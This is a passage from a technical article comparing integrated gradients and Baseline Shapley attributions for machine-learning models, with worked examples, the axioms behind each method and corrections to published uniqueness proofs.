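$$\frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_i^2\, \partial x_j} = 0 \quad \text{for all } i \neq j.$$

In words, the model's curvature in one feature must not depend on any other feature. The function $x_1^5 + \sin x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ meets this condition, but $x_1x_2^2$ does not, because its curvature in $x_2$ is $2x_1$.

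The two methods agree for many ordinary statistical models. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, point out that they agree for regressions that combine arbitrary smooth main effects with products of any number of different features. They also agree for a logistic regression without interaction terms if we explain its log-odds, which are linear, but not if we explain the probability.

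Neural networks almost never meet the condition for the two methods to agree. For a smooth activation function $\sigma$ applied to the weighted sum $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the third derivative taken twice in $x_1$ and once in $x_2$ is $w_1^2w_2\,\sigma'''$. This is zero everywhere only if one of the weights is zero or $\sigma$ is a polynomial of degree two or less, and practical activation functions are not polynomials of this kind.

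### Interaction on either side of the diagonal

With two features, we can see exactly where the gap comes from. Write $F_1$ for the slope $\partial F/\partial t_1$ and $F_{12}$ for the mixed derivative $\partial^2 F/\partial t_1 \partial t_2$, which measures how fast the slope in one feature changes as the other feature moves. It is the strength of the interaction at a point. The slope on the diagonal equals the slope on the bottom edge of the square plus the interaction that accumulates on the way up:

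$$F_1(t,t) = F_1(t,0) + \int_0^t F_{12}(t,u)\,du.$$

Integrating over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = F(1,0) - F(0,0) + \iint_{t_1 > t_2} F_{12}\,dt_1dt_2.$$

The formula for the second feature is the same with the roles swapped. Integrated gradients therefore gives each feature what it adds alone, plus all the interaction in the triangle where that feature is ahead of the other. Baseline Shapley also gives each feature what it adds alone, but it splits the interaction over the whole square evenly. Subtracting,

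$$\mathrm{gap}_1 = \frac12\left(\iint_{t_1 > t_2} F_{12}\,dt_1dt_2 - \iint_{t_2 > t_1} F_{12}\,dt_1dt_2\right).$$

For the cubic $(5t_1 + t_2)^3$, the mixed derivative is $30(5t_1 + t_2)$. Its integral is 55 over the triangle where $t_1 > t_2$ and 35 over the triangle where $t_2 > t_1$. The first feature contributes 125 alone, and the second contributes 1. Integrated gradients adds 55 to the first contribution and 35 to the second, for totals of 180 and 36. Baseline Shapley adds 45 to each contribution instead, for totals of 170 and 46.

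Ward and colleagues reach a similar result using Stokes' theorem, which converts an integral around a closed curve into an integral over the area inside it. Each of the two edge routes forms a triangle with the diagonal. The triangles have equal areas and lie on opposite sides of the diagonal, so if the mixed derivative is constant, their effects cancel when we average over the two routes. For more features, they pair every order of arrival with its reverse and show that the effects cancel in the same way. Their result covers additive functions plus products of two features. This class is narrower than Sun and Sundararajan's because it excludes products such as $x_1x_2x_3$, and Ward and colleagues do not show that functions outside it must have a gap.

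Sun and Sundararajan use the triangles to prove that their condition is necessary. If the two methods agree for every baseline and explained input, then in every rectangle the mixed derivative of $f$ has the same integral over the triangle above the diagonal as over the one below. When a rectangle is cut into four equal quarters, its diagonal splits the lower-left and upper-right quarters into triangles, and within each of these quarters the two integrals are again equal. Subtracting them from the integrals over the large triangles shows that the mixed derivative has the same integral over the upper-left quarter as over the lower-right quarter.

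The lower-right quarter is the upper-left one moved right by its width and down by its height. Repeating the step gives a descending staircase of small rectangles, all with the same integral. Shrinking the rectangles shows that the mixed derivative has the same value at any two points where one lies below and to the right of the other. For any two points in the plane, there is a third that lies below and to the right of both, so the mixed derivative is a constant $c$. Subtracting $c\,x_1x_2$ from $f$ leaves a function with no interaction, which is additive. With more than two features, the same argument applies to each pair while the others stay fixed, which gives the third-derivative test.

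The proof requires the two methods to agree for all pairs of inputs. For a single pair, the triangles can balance by symmetry. For example, both methods give each feature 4 for the cubic $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Matching attributions for one prediction are therefore no evidence that a model belongs to Sun and Sundararajan's class.

### How each method divides a product

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, prove that every function can be written in exactly one way as a sum of pure interactions, which they call synergies. A pure interaction of a set of features depends on exactly those features and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. With a baseline of zero, $a + bx_1^2 + c\sin x_2 + dx_1x_2^2$ consists of a constant, one term for each feature alone, and the pure interaction $dx_1x_2^2$.

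The value of a pure interaction at the explained input is its Harsanyi dividend. Both methods are linear and give nothing to features that a function does not use, so they divide each dividend only among the features in that interaction. They therefore assign the same total to each interaction and differ only in how they divide it. Baseline Shapley always divides it equally, whereas the split under integrated gradients depends on how the interaction grows along the diagonal.

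The contrast is clearest for a monomial, a product of powers such as $f = x_1^{m_1}\cdots x_k^{m_k}$, with a baseline of zero and every exponent at least 1. Let $M$ be the sum of the exponents. On the line from the baseline to $x$, the point is $\alpha x$, and

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = m_i\,\alpha^{M-1} f(x).$$

Integrating $\alpha^{M-1}$ from 0 to 1 gives $1/M$. The monomial is a pure interaction of its $k$ features, so Baseline Shapley divides it equally. Hence

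$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{m_i}{M}\,f(x), \qquad \mathrm{BS}_i = \frac{1}{k}\,f(x).$$

Integrated gradients splits a monomial among its variables in proportion to their exponents, while Baseline Shapley splits it equally. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, integrated gradients gives 1/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$, while Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 to each.

Which split is better is disputed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2,2)$, where integrated gradients gives the first feature 100/101 of the output. They call the equal split "intuitively incorrect", given what we know about the function. Belahcen and Mussard test $x_1x_2^2$ with 1/3 and 2/3 as the ground truth, and call the equal split an "irreducible bias". But these shares are the truth only if one has already decided to measure along the diagonal. The equal split can also be defended, because the product is zero if either factor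 is missing, however large the exponent of the other, so both are equally indispensable.

With another baseline, the rule applies to powers of the changes $x_i - x'_i$ instead of powers of $x_i$. This explains the behaviour of $x_1^2x_2^2$. The exponents are equal, so with a baseline of zero the two methods agree for every explained input. For a baseline $(c, d)$, let $u$ and $v$ be the changes in the two features. The function becomes $(c+u)^2(d+v)^2$, and the terms that involve both changes are

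$$4cd\,uv + 2c\,uv^2 + 2d\,u^2v + u^2v^2.$$

The two terms in the middle have unequal exponents. Integrated gradients gives the first feature 1/3 of $2c\,uv^2$ and 2/3 of $2d\,u^2v$, where Baseline Shapley gives it half of each, so

$$\mathrm{gap}_1 = \tfrac13\,uv\,(du - cv).$$

For example, with baseline $(1,0)$ and input $(2,1)$, Baseline Shapley assigns 1.5 and 2.5 to the two features, while integrated gradients assigns about 1.17 and 2.83. If both features change, the two methods agree only when the input and the baseline lie on one line through the origin.

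The monomial rule extends beyond polynomials. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that if an attribution method is linear, follows this rule, and gives a function the limit of the attributions to its Taylor polynomials, then it must be integrated gradients. They state this for all analytic functions, but the argument requires the Taylor series around the baseline to converge all the way to the explained input. The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, a common activation function, is analytic, but its series around $z = 0$ converges only when $|z|$ is less than $\pi$.

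### What makes the gap large

Taylor series also show how the gap grows with distance. Products of different features have no gap, so the lowest-order terms that matter are those of the form $x_i^2x_j$. Write $\Delta_i = x_i - x'_i$, and $f_{iij}$ for the third derivative in Sun and Sundararajan's test, taken at the baseline. Applying the monomial rule to the third-order terms gives

$$\mathrm{gap}_i \approx \frac{1}{12}\sum_{j \neq i} \Delta_i\Delta_j\left(f_{iij}\,\Delta_i - f_{ijj}\,\Delta_j\right).$$

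The formula is exact for polynomials of degree three. For the cubic from $(0,0)$ to $(5,1)$, all the third derivatives are 6, and the gap is $5(30-6)/12 = 10$. For other smooth functions, the formula gives the leading term of the gap when the changes are small. Halving all the changes divides the gap by about eight but the leading interaction terms by only four. A baseline close to the input being explained therefore makes the two methods agree even if the features interact strongly.

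The number of features matters too. Consider $(x_1 + \dots + x_n)^3$ with a baseline of zero, and let $T$ be the sum of the features and $Q$ the sum of their squares. The formula gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_iT^2, \qquad \mathrm{gap}_i = \tfrac12\,x_i\,(x_iT - Q).$$

If all the features are positive and none makes up more than 2 percent of the sum, the gap between each feature's Shapley value and its integrated gradient is at most 1 percent of the integrated gradient. The gap is small because, as in the example with many small shareholders, a random coalition is almost a perfect sample of the whole.

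Having many features does not guarantee agreement, however. Suppose 50 features equal 1 and another 50 equal −1. Their sum stays at zero all along the diagonal, where the cubic is flat, so integrated gradients gives every feature zero. In a random coalition, the positive and negative features rarely balance exactly. When half the features have been added, the sum is typically about 5 away from zero, where the cubic is steep. Baseline Shapley therefore gives each positive feature 50 and each negative feature −50, though its attributions also add up to zero, as they must.

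### Opposite signs

The two methods can also disagree on whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Let $f = x_1h(x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and explained input $(1,1)$. The function $h$ is the effect of the first feature, which depends on the second. If $x_1$ arrives first, it adds $h(0)$, and if it arrives last, it adds $h(1)$. On the diagonal, its slope at time $t$ is $h(t)$. So

$$\mathrm{BS}_1 = \frac{h(0) + h(1)}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 h(t)\,dt.$$

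Baseline Shapley averages the effect at the two end points, while integrated gradients averages it over the whole interval. Baseline Shapley's formula is the trapezoid rule with a single trapezoid, a crude approximation to the integral. The approximation is exact when $h$ is a straight line, too high when $h$ curves upwards and too low when $h$ curves downwards.

Now let $h(x_2) = 1 - 12x_2(1-x_2)$. At both ends the effect of $x_1$ is 1, but halfway between them it is −2, and it is negative over about four-fifths of the interval. The output rises from 0 to 1, and the methods divide this increase as follows:

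| | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | −1 | 2 |

Each row is correct for what its method measures. If $x_2$ can only be 0 or 1, switching on $x_1$ always raises the output by 1, and $x_2$ makes no difference. If the two features instead rise together, $x_1$ lowers the output for most of the way, while $x_2$ first lowers the output and then raises it by more than it lowered it.

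The two methods can give a feature attributions of opposite sign only if the feature's effect changes sign somewhere in the box. Sun and Sundararajan note that both methods satisfy conditional nonnegativity, which means that a feature's attribution cannot be negative if raising the feature never lowers the output and the feature is higher in the explained input than in the baseline. When a feature's effect is always in the same direction, the methods may still disagree about the size of its attribution.

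Belahcen and Mussard found that cholesterol's share of one interaction in a heart-disease model changed sign depending on how they divided the interaction. They compared a patient without the disease to one with it, and examined the joint effect of cholesterol, maximum heart rate and an electrocardiogram reading taken during exercise. The interaction added 0.0103 to the model's score. An equal split gives each feature 0.0034, but when they cut the features into small steps, cholesterol received −0.0044, heart rate 0.0069 and the electrocardiogram reading 0.0077. The model was an ensemble of decision trees, so these figures come from a finite grid rather than an integral.

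Belahcen and Mussard call the positive figure for cholesterol a sign error that could mislead doctors. The example shows that sign reversals happen in trained models, but the negative figure is no more reliable as a medical finding than the positive one. Both figures describe one small interaction inside a model, and neither includes what cholesterol adds on its own.

### Networks with rectified linear units

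A network with rectified linear units is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the network is a linear function inside each one. Features therefore interact only across the boundaries between regions, where some unit switches on or off. If no unit switches anywhere in the box between the baseline and the explained input, the network is linear there and the gap between the two methods is zero. This is easy to check for units in the first layer. The weighted sum that enters such a unit takes its largest and smallest values at corners of the box, so the unit cannot switch if both values have the same sign.

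In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of the units plus a constant, so the gap is the same weighted sum of the units' gaps. Only units that switch inside the box and respond to at least two of the changing features can contribute. In deeper networks, interactions from different layers combine, and the gap no longer splits into one term per unit.

These functions are not smooth, but the triangle formula still works in the limit. We can replace $\max(0,z)$ with the softplus function $\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})/\alpha$, which rounds off the kink and approaches the original as $\alpha$ grows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove, in their paper on the axioms of integrated gradients, that the rounded network's attributions approach the original's as long as the diagonal does not run along a kink. Baseline Shapley also converges, because it depends only on outputs. In the rounded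 network, the interaction of a first-layer unit is concentrated in a narrow band around the line where the unit switches, and the gap depends on how much of the band lies on each side of the diagonal.

The minimum of two numbers is a simple example, since $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(5,1)$, the output rises from 0 to 1. In unit coordinates, the term $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ switches on or off at the line $t_2 = 5t_1$, which lies on the side of the diagonal where $t_2 > t_1$. So $x_2$ is the smaller number all along the diagonal, and integrated gradients gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. For Baseline Shapley, the hybrid inputs $(5,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both produce 0, so whichever feature is changed last gets the full credit, and each feature gets 0.5 on average.

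Sundararajan and Najmi give 2.5 and −1.5 as the Baseline Shapley values for this example, but under their own definition of Baseline Shapley, the result is 0.5 each. The printed values come from a different value function, which leaves absent features out of the minimum. With only $x_1$ present, that minimum is 5, and adding $x_2$ lowers it to 1.

The minimum also shows that integrated gradients attributions can change abruptly. At $(1.01, 1)$ the method gives all the credit to $x_2$, and at $(1, 1.01)$ it gives all of it to $x_1$. At $(1,1)$ the diagonal runs along the kink, so the attributions are undefined. Baseline Shapley splits the credit evenly in all three cases.

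The maximum of two inputs, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, behaves similarly. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns $x_1$ its full value if $x_1 > x_2$, and nothing if $x_1 < x_2$. At $(0.2, 0.8)$, the output equals $x_2$ along the whole straight path from the baseline, so integrated gradients assigns 0 to $x_1$ and 0.8 to $x_2$, while Baseline Shapley assigns 0.1 and 0.7. Feng and colleagues print the condition as $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, which would incorrectly give $x_1$ an integrated gradients attribution of 0.2 at this point.

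Another common pattern is saturation, where the output stops rising once the evidence is strong enough. The function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, which equals $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, adds two features up to a cap of 1. From $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$, the sum reaches the cap a third of the way along the diagonal. Until then, $x_1$ increases twice as fast as $x_2$, so integrated gradients gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$. In Baseline Shapley, whichever feature is added first gets all the credit, because either one can reach the cap alone. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2.

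If $x_1$ is 9 instead of 2, the corner outputs stay the same, so Baseline Shapley still gives 1/2 to each feature. Integrated gradients now gives 9/10 to $x_1$ and 1/10 to $x_2$, even though the increase in $x_1$ did not change the output.

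## Which properties does each have that the other lacks?

Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley both satisfy completeness, symmetry, linearity and dummy, the four axioms that single out the Shapley value in a finite game. Yet for the capped sum $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(9,1)$, integrated gradients splits the credit 9 to 1, while Baseline Shapley splits it evenly. The two features are interchangeable in this function, but symmetry requires equal shares only if they also have the same baseline value and the same explained value. The axiom does not apply here because the explained values are 9 and 1.

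### Why four axioms are not enough

In a finite game, the four axioms allow only one attribution, and the proof is short. Corner interpolation expresses any game as a sum of products such as $c\,t_1t_3$. In each product, the players that appear are interchangeable and all the others are dummies, so completeness, symmetry and dummy determine how to divide it. By linearity, the attribution for the whole game is the sum of these divisions. Continuous features also allow interactions such as $x_1x_2^2$, whose variables are not interchangeable, and the four axioms do not determine how to divide these.

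Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms when features are continuous. For example, any weighted average of integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley satisfies them. For the cubic $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, such averages can give the first feature any attribution from 170 to 180.

The further axioms used to compare the methods come from the economics of cost sharing, particularly *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995). Both methods satisfy one of these axioms, affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's unit or zero point changes and the model is adjusted to match. For example, a model that takes a temperature should get the same explanation in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The choice between the methods depends on whether one requires demand monotonicity, which selects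 Baseline Shapley, or proportionality, which selects integrated gradients.

### Demand monotonicity

If the output never falls when feature $i$ rises, demand monotonicity requires that raising the explained value of feature $i$, with everything else fixed, never lowers its attribution. Baseline Shapley has this property because raising the explained value cannot lower the output when the feature is present and does not change it when the feature is absent.

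Integrated gradients can reduce a feature's share when that feature's value rises, even if the output rises too. This happens because raising the feature changes the direction of the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the method measures slopes at different points. For example, for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the output from 0.9 to 1. The integrated-gradients share of $x_1$ drops from 0.9 to 0, while its Baseline Shapley share rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

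The drop is sudden because the minimum has a kink, but the failure also occurs with smoother functions. Two resistors in parallel, with resistances $x_1$ and $x_2$, have a combined resistance of $x_1x_2/(x_1+x_2)$, which rises when either resistance rises. With $x_2 = 1$ and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the first resistor a share of $x_1/(1+x_1)^2$. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 lowers this share from 0.25 to about 0.19, although the combined resistance rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The Baseline Shapley share rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

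This matters when people compare explanations across cases. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) discusses credit scoring, where the predicted probability of default should never fall as the number of overdue payments rises. With integrated gradients, an applicant with more overdue payments can receive a smaller attribution for them than an otherwise identical applicant with fewer.

A threshold model shows why the axiom leads to Baseline Shapley. Let the output be 1 if $x_1 \geq a$ and $x_2 \geq b$, and 0 otherwise. On any route from the baseline to the input, the feature that crosses its threshold last gets all the credit. Under affine scale invariance, the route has the same shape in unit coordinates for every input, and the first threshold lies at $a/x_1$ in those coordinates. Raising $x_1$ lowers $a/x_1$, so $x_1$ crosses its threshold earlier. On some routes $x_2$ then becomes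 the last to cross, and $x_1$ loses credit. The only routes that avoid this for all thresholds are the edge routes, on which one feature completes its move before the other begins. Symmetry then gives both orders equal weight.

Friedman and Moulin similarly show that, among cost-sharing methods that satisfy additivity (a weaker form of linearity) and dummy, only averages over orders of arrival satisfy both scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Scale invariance is essential because a third method, serial cost sharing, also satisfies demand monotonicity but depends on the units. Sundararajan and Najmi extend the result to models, showing that Baseline Shapley is the only attribution method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity, subject to some technical conditions.

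### Proportionality

Proportionality requires that if a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, each feature's attribution is proportional to its value. In cost sharing, this means customers who buy the same good pay the same price per unit.

Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom because all the partial derivatives of such a model are equal to each other at every point, so each feature's attribution is its value times the same average derivative. For the cubic at $(5,1)$, integrated gradients attributes 180 and 36 to the two features, which matches the 5 to 1 ratio of their values. Baseline Shapley attributes 170 and 46, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1.

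Together with affine scale invariance, the axiom extends to any function of a weighted sum, such as the probability from a logistic regression. Suppose the log-odds are −2 at the baseline, and two features add 3 and 1 to them. The probability rises from 0.119 to 0.881. Integrated gradients splits this increase 3 to 1, into 0.571 and 0.190. Baseline Shapley splits it about 4 to 1, into 0.612 and 0.150. Only integrated gradients matches the 3 to 1 ratio that a reader would calculate from the regression's coefficients.

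Proportionality looks like a weak requirement, since few models depend only on a sum, but linearity spreads its effect to all the others. For example,

$$x_1x_2^2 = \tfrac16\left[(x_1+2x_2)^3 - 2(x_1+x_2)^3 + x_1^3 - 6x_2^3\right].$$

At $(1,1)$, the first cube equals 27, which proportionality divides into 9 for $x_1$ and 18 for $x_2$. The second cube equals 8, and each feature gets 4. The last two terms involve one feature each. The share of $x_1$ is $(9 - 2 \cdot 4 + 1)/6 = 1/3$, the same as under integrated gradients. Combinations like this produce every polynomial, and polynomials approximate every smooth function.

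Sundararajan and Najmi state that, under technical conditions, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and proportionality. Friedman and Moulin show that no method satisfying additivity and dummy has both demand monotonicity and the cost-sharing version of proportionality, so the two results cannot be combined into one.

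### Changing the scale of one feature

Affine scale invariance covers only linear changes of scale. Suppose a model computes $x_1x_2^2$, and an engineer replaces the second feature with $u = x_2^2$. The model becomes $x_1u$ and makes the same predictions. At $(1,1)$, Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2 in both versions, but the share that integrated gradients gives $x_1$ rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

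Recoding a single feature only relabels its two values at the corners of the box, but it changes which paths are straight. If $u = x_2^k$, a line that is straight in $x_2$ is curved in $u$. The model becomes $x_1u^{2/k}$, and integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a share of $k/(k+2)$. That share is 5/6 for $k = 10$, and other choices of $k$ produce any share between 0 and 1.

A network that takes income in dollars and one that takes the logarithm of income can make identical predictions for every applicant and still get different integrated-gradients explanations. Users of the method therefore have to choose a scale for each feature, for example by deciding whether equal steps in income should be equal dollar amounts or equal percentage changes.

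### Mixing and merging features

The situation reverses when a recoding mixes several features linearly. Chen and colleagues consider a lender who counts payments overdue by less than three months, $x_1$, and by more than three months, $x_2$. Another lender might record the total number of overdue payments and the number overdue by more than three months. With a third feature $x_3$, the two versions of the model are

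$$\sigma(-10 + x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3) \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma(-10 + \tilde x_1 + \tilde x_2 + x_3),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\tilde x_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $\tilde x_2 = x_2$. They agree for every applicant. Chen and colleagues use the extreme case $(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (0, 40, 20)$ with a baseline of zero, where the output rises from almost 0 to almost 1. The payment history, meaning both overdue counts together, gets the following approximate share:

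| Recorded features | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Under three months, over three months | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Total, over three months | 2/3 | 4/5 |

In the original version, $x_2$ and $x_3$ can each raise the output to almost 1 alone, so Baseline Shapley gives them half each. In the recoded version, three features can do this, and two of them belong to the payment history. Integrated gradients assigns credit in proportion to contributions to the weighted sum, and the payment history contributes 80 out of 100 in both versions. More generally, a linear change of coordinates keeps straight lines straight but moves the other corners of the box.

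Word embeddings are a natural application because their individual coordinates usually have no meaning. Rotating the axes of the embedding and adjusting the network to match leaves each word's total under integrated gradients unchanged, but can change its total under Baseline Shapley if each coordinate is a player. Treating each word as a single player removes this dependence on the axes. Chen and colleagues show that the Shapley value of a group treated as one player is unaffected by any invertible recoding within the group, linear or not. With one feature per group, this is the invariance of Baseline Shapley to changes of scale.

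Merging features into one player can change their joint Shapley value, however. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/3, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ together get 2/3. Merging them leaves two players, both needed for a nonzero output, so the joint share of $x_2$ and $x_3$ falls to 1/2. Under integrated gradients it stays at 2/3, because $x_2$ and $x_3$ already move together along the diagonal.

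Merging can also raise a Shapley share. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature gets 1/3. If two of them merge, the merged feature alone makes the output 1 and the third never changes it, so the pair's joint share rises from 2/3 to 1.

The product example helps explain the dispute over $x_1x_2^2$, because this function is $x_1x_2x_3$ with $x_3$ set equal to $x_2$. Integrated gradients gives the squared feature 2/3, the total that two separate features would get, while Baseline Shapley gives it 1/2, the share of one player out of two. The question of how to divide a monomial is therefore the same as whether merging features should change their total attribution.

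The features of an image can be pixels or patches, and those of a text can be word fragments or whole words. Under integrated gradients, a patch's attribution is the sum of its pixels' attributions. Under Baseline Shapley, the analyst must calculate a patch's attribution separately, and the result depends on how they divide the image into features.

Economists care about merging because customers could lower their bills by combining or splitting their orders. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* proves that, for goods in whole units, the Aumann-Shapley method is the only one that satisfies additivity and dummy and never rewards combining or splitting. Pixels do not act strategically, so this argument does not apply to networks. The better reason to want the property there is that the division of an image into features is arbitrary.

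### Flaws in the uniqueness proofs

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", the 2017 paper that introduced integrated gradients, used two claims to argue that the method is unique, and both turned out to be false. The first was that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance (two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions). The second was that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

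The claim about path methods relied on Eric Friedman's 2004 cost-sharing theorem. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that this theorem assumes costs that never fall as demand rises and shares that are never negative. A network's output can go up or down, so its attributions must be able to take either sign. Without the restriction on sign, methods whose paths double back also satisfy the axioms.

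Their counterexample uses $x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and explained input $(1,0)$. The route goes from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, then to $(1,1)$ and finally to $(1,0)$. The product rises by 1 while $x_1$ increases and falls by 1 while $x_2$ decreases, so $x_1$ receives 1 and $x_2$ receives −1. These attributions satisfy completeness because they sum to 0 and the output is 0 at both ends. But $x_2$ receives −1 even though it has the same value in the baseline and the explained input. Any average of routes without backtracking would give it 0.

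Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values to their explained values. For continuously differentiable models, the only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are averages over routes on which no feature reverses direction. The proof adds a steep linear function to the model so that the sum never decreases, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and subtracts the linear function's attributions. The result extends to networks with rectified linear units as long as the routes do not run along kinks.

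Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, refuted the claim about symmetry. Symmetry doesn't constrain features with different baseline or explained values, so a method can follow the straight line whenever the axiom applies and a curve otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example for features between 0 and 1, where feature $i$ follows $x'_i + \Delta_i t^{\Delta_i^2}$, with $\Delta_i = x_i - x'_i$. Two features that change by the same amount complete the same fraction of their change at every $t$, but two that change by 1 and 1/2 do not, so their path is curved. Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line.

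They also correct the original proof of completeness, which assumed only that the model is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would assign zero attribution. Completeness holds if the model's slopes are bounded and it is differentiable at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input.

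Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness results have a related flaw. They argue that linearity and affine scale invariance are enough to turn any attribution problem into the difference of two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with one feature, a method that assigns it $f(x') - f(x)$, the change in output with the wrong sign. This method satisfies both axioms but gives negative cost shares. Adding non-decreasing positivity makes the reduction valid. Lundstrom and colleagues mention the problem only for the integrated gradients result, but Sundararajan and Najmi derive the Baseline Shapley result from the same reduction. Their formal statements for models also omit completeness, so a method that gives every feature zero would satisfy both lists of axioms. The safe version of each result includes both completeness and non-decreasing positivity.

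In their original argument for SHAP, Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry followed from their other axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with a method that adds the features in one fixed order. It satisfies the other axioms but gives all the credit for $x_1x_2x_3$ to the last feature.

### Four characterizations of integrated gradients

In the 2025 journal version of their paper on the axioms, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four replacements for the original uniqueness claim:

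- Among methods that use a single route on which no feature turns back, only integrated gradients satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance.
- Among all baseline methods, only integrated gradients satisfies completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality.
- Only integrated gradients satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity, an axiom that compares slopes across features.
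- For analytic functions, only integrated gradients satisfies the monomial rule and the Taylor-polynomial condition described earlier.

The single-route theorem closes the loophole that Lerma and Lucas found. Affine scale invariance fixes one shape of route for all inputs. In unit coordinates every feature goes from 0 to 1, so symmetry always applies and keeps the features equal along the route. But the theorem excludes Baseline Shapley by assumption, because that method averages over $n!$ routes. The monomial theorem also gives little reason to prefer one method over the other, because it assumes the disputed split of credit.

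Symmetric monotonicity is more informative. Suppose one model's slope in feature $i$ is nowhere greater than another model's slope in feature $j$. The axiom then requires that the attribution of $i$ in the first model, per unit of change in $i$, be no greater than the attribution of $j$ in the second, per unit of change in $j$. For example, the slope of $x_1x_2^2$ in $x_1$ and the slope of $x_2^3/3$ in $x_2$ are both $x_2^2$, so at $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zero, the two attributions must be equal. The second function depends only on $x_2$, which gets the whole output of 1/3, so $x_1$ must also get 1/3 in the first. It does under integrated gradients but not under Baseline Shapley.

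Baseline Shapley satisfies the weaker axiom, which compares the same feature in two models. The choice between it and integrated gradients therefore depends on whether different features with equal slopes should get equal credit. That is reasonable for two pixels, which share a scale, but less clearly reasonable for age and income. For networks with rectified linear units, the theorem needs either non-decreasing positivity or a version of the axiom that allows for points where the gradient is undefined.

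### Do the axioms suit explanation?

A uniqueness theorem shows that only one method satisfies a list of properties, but it doesn't show that those properties are desirable. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, argue that the Shapley axioms provide little justification for explaining models. In their view, the axioms govern only how to summarize the worths of coalitions, and the choice of value function that defines those worths matters more. They consider only completeness essential, because it ties the attributions to the quantity under study.

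Part of this objection does not apply to Sundararajan and Najmi's theorems, which state their axioms for the model, not for a game derived from it. Once the baseline is fixed, the axioms for Baseline Shapley determine both its value function and its averaging rule. But Il Idrissi and colleagues are right that the usual reasons for the axioms come from problems about people. For example, a customer who orders more should not pay less, and two buyers of the same corn should pay the same price. These reasons do not apply to features, which do not buy anything. Completeness alone cannot replace these axioms, however, because both methods and infinitely many others satisfy it.

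Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems at first more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists. They argue that the distinctive axioms indicate the contexts in which integrated gradients is preferable, and they expect other properties to favour other methods elsewhere. This claim is much weaker than the one made in 2017, but the theorems can support it. Each axiom therefore needs an argument from the application. For example, the need to compare loan applicants supports demand monotonicity, and the need to combine pixels into patches supports indifference to merging.

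## What do SHAP and integrated-gradients programs actually compute?

Suppose an analyst explains the cubic $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$ with two programs. One computes integrated gradients from the baseline $(0,0)$. The other is a SHAP program that uses two reference inputs, $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$, and averages over them. Even if neither program makes a numerical error, their results look very different:

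| Calculation | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ | 180 | 36 | 216 |
| Baseline Shapley from $(0,0)$ | 170 | 46 | 216 |
| Baseline Shapley from $(2,2)$ | 234 | −82 | 152 |
| SHAP program (average of the two Baseline Shapley rows) | 202 | −18 | 184 |

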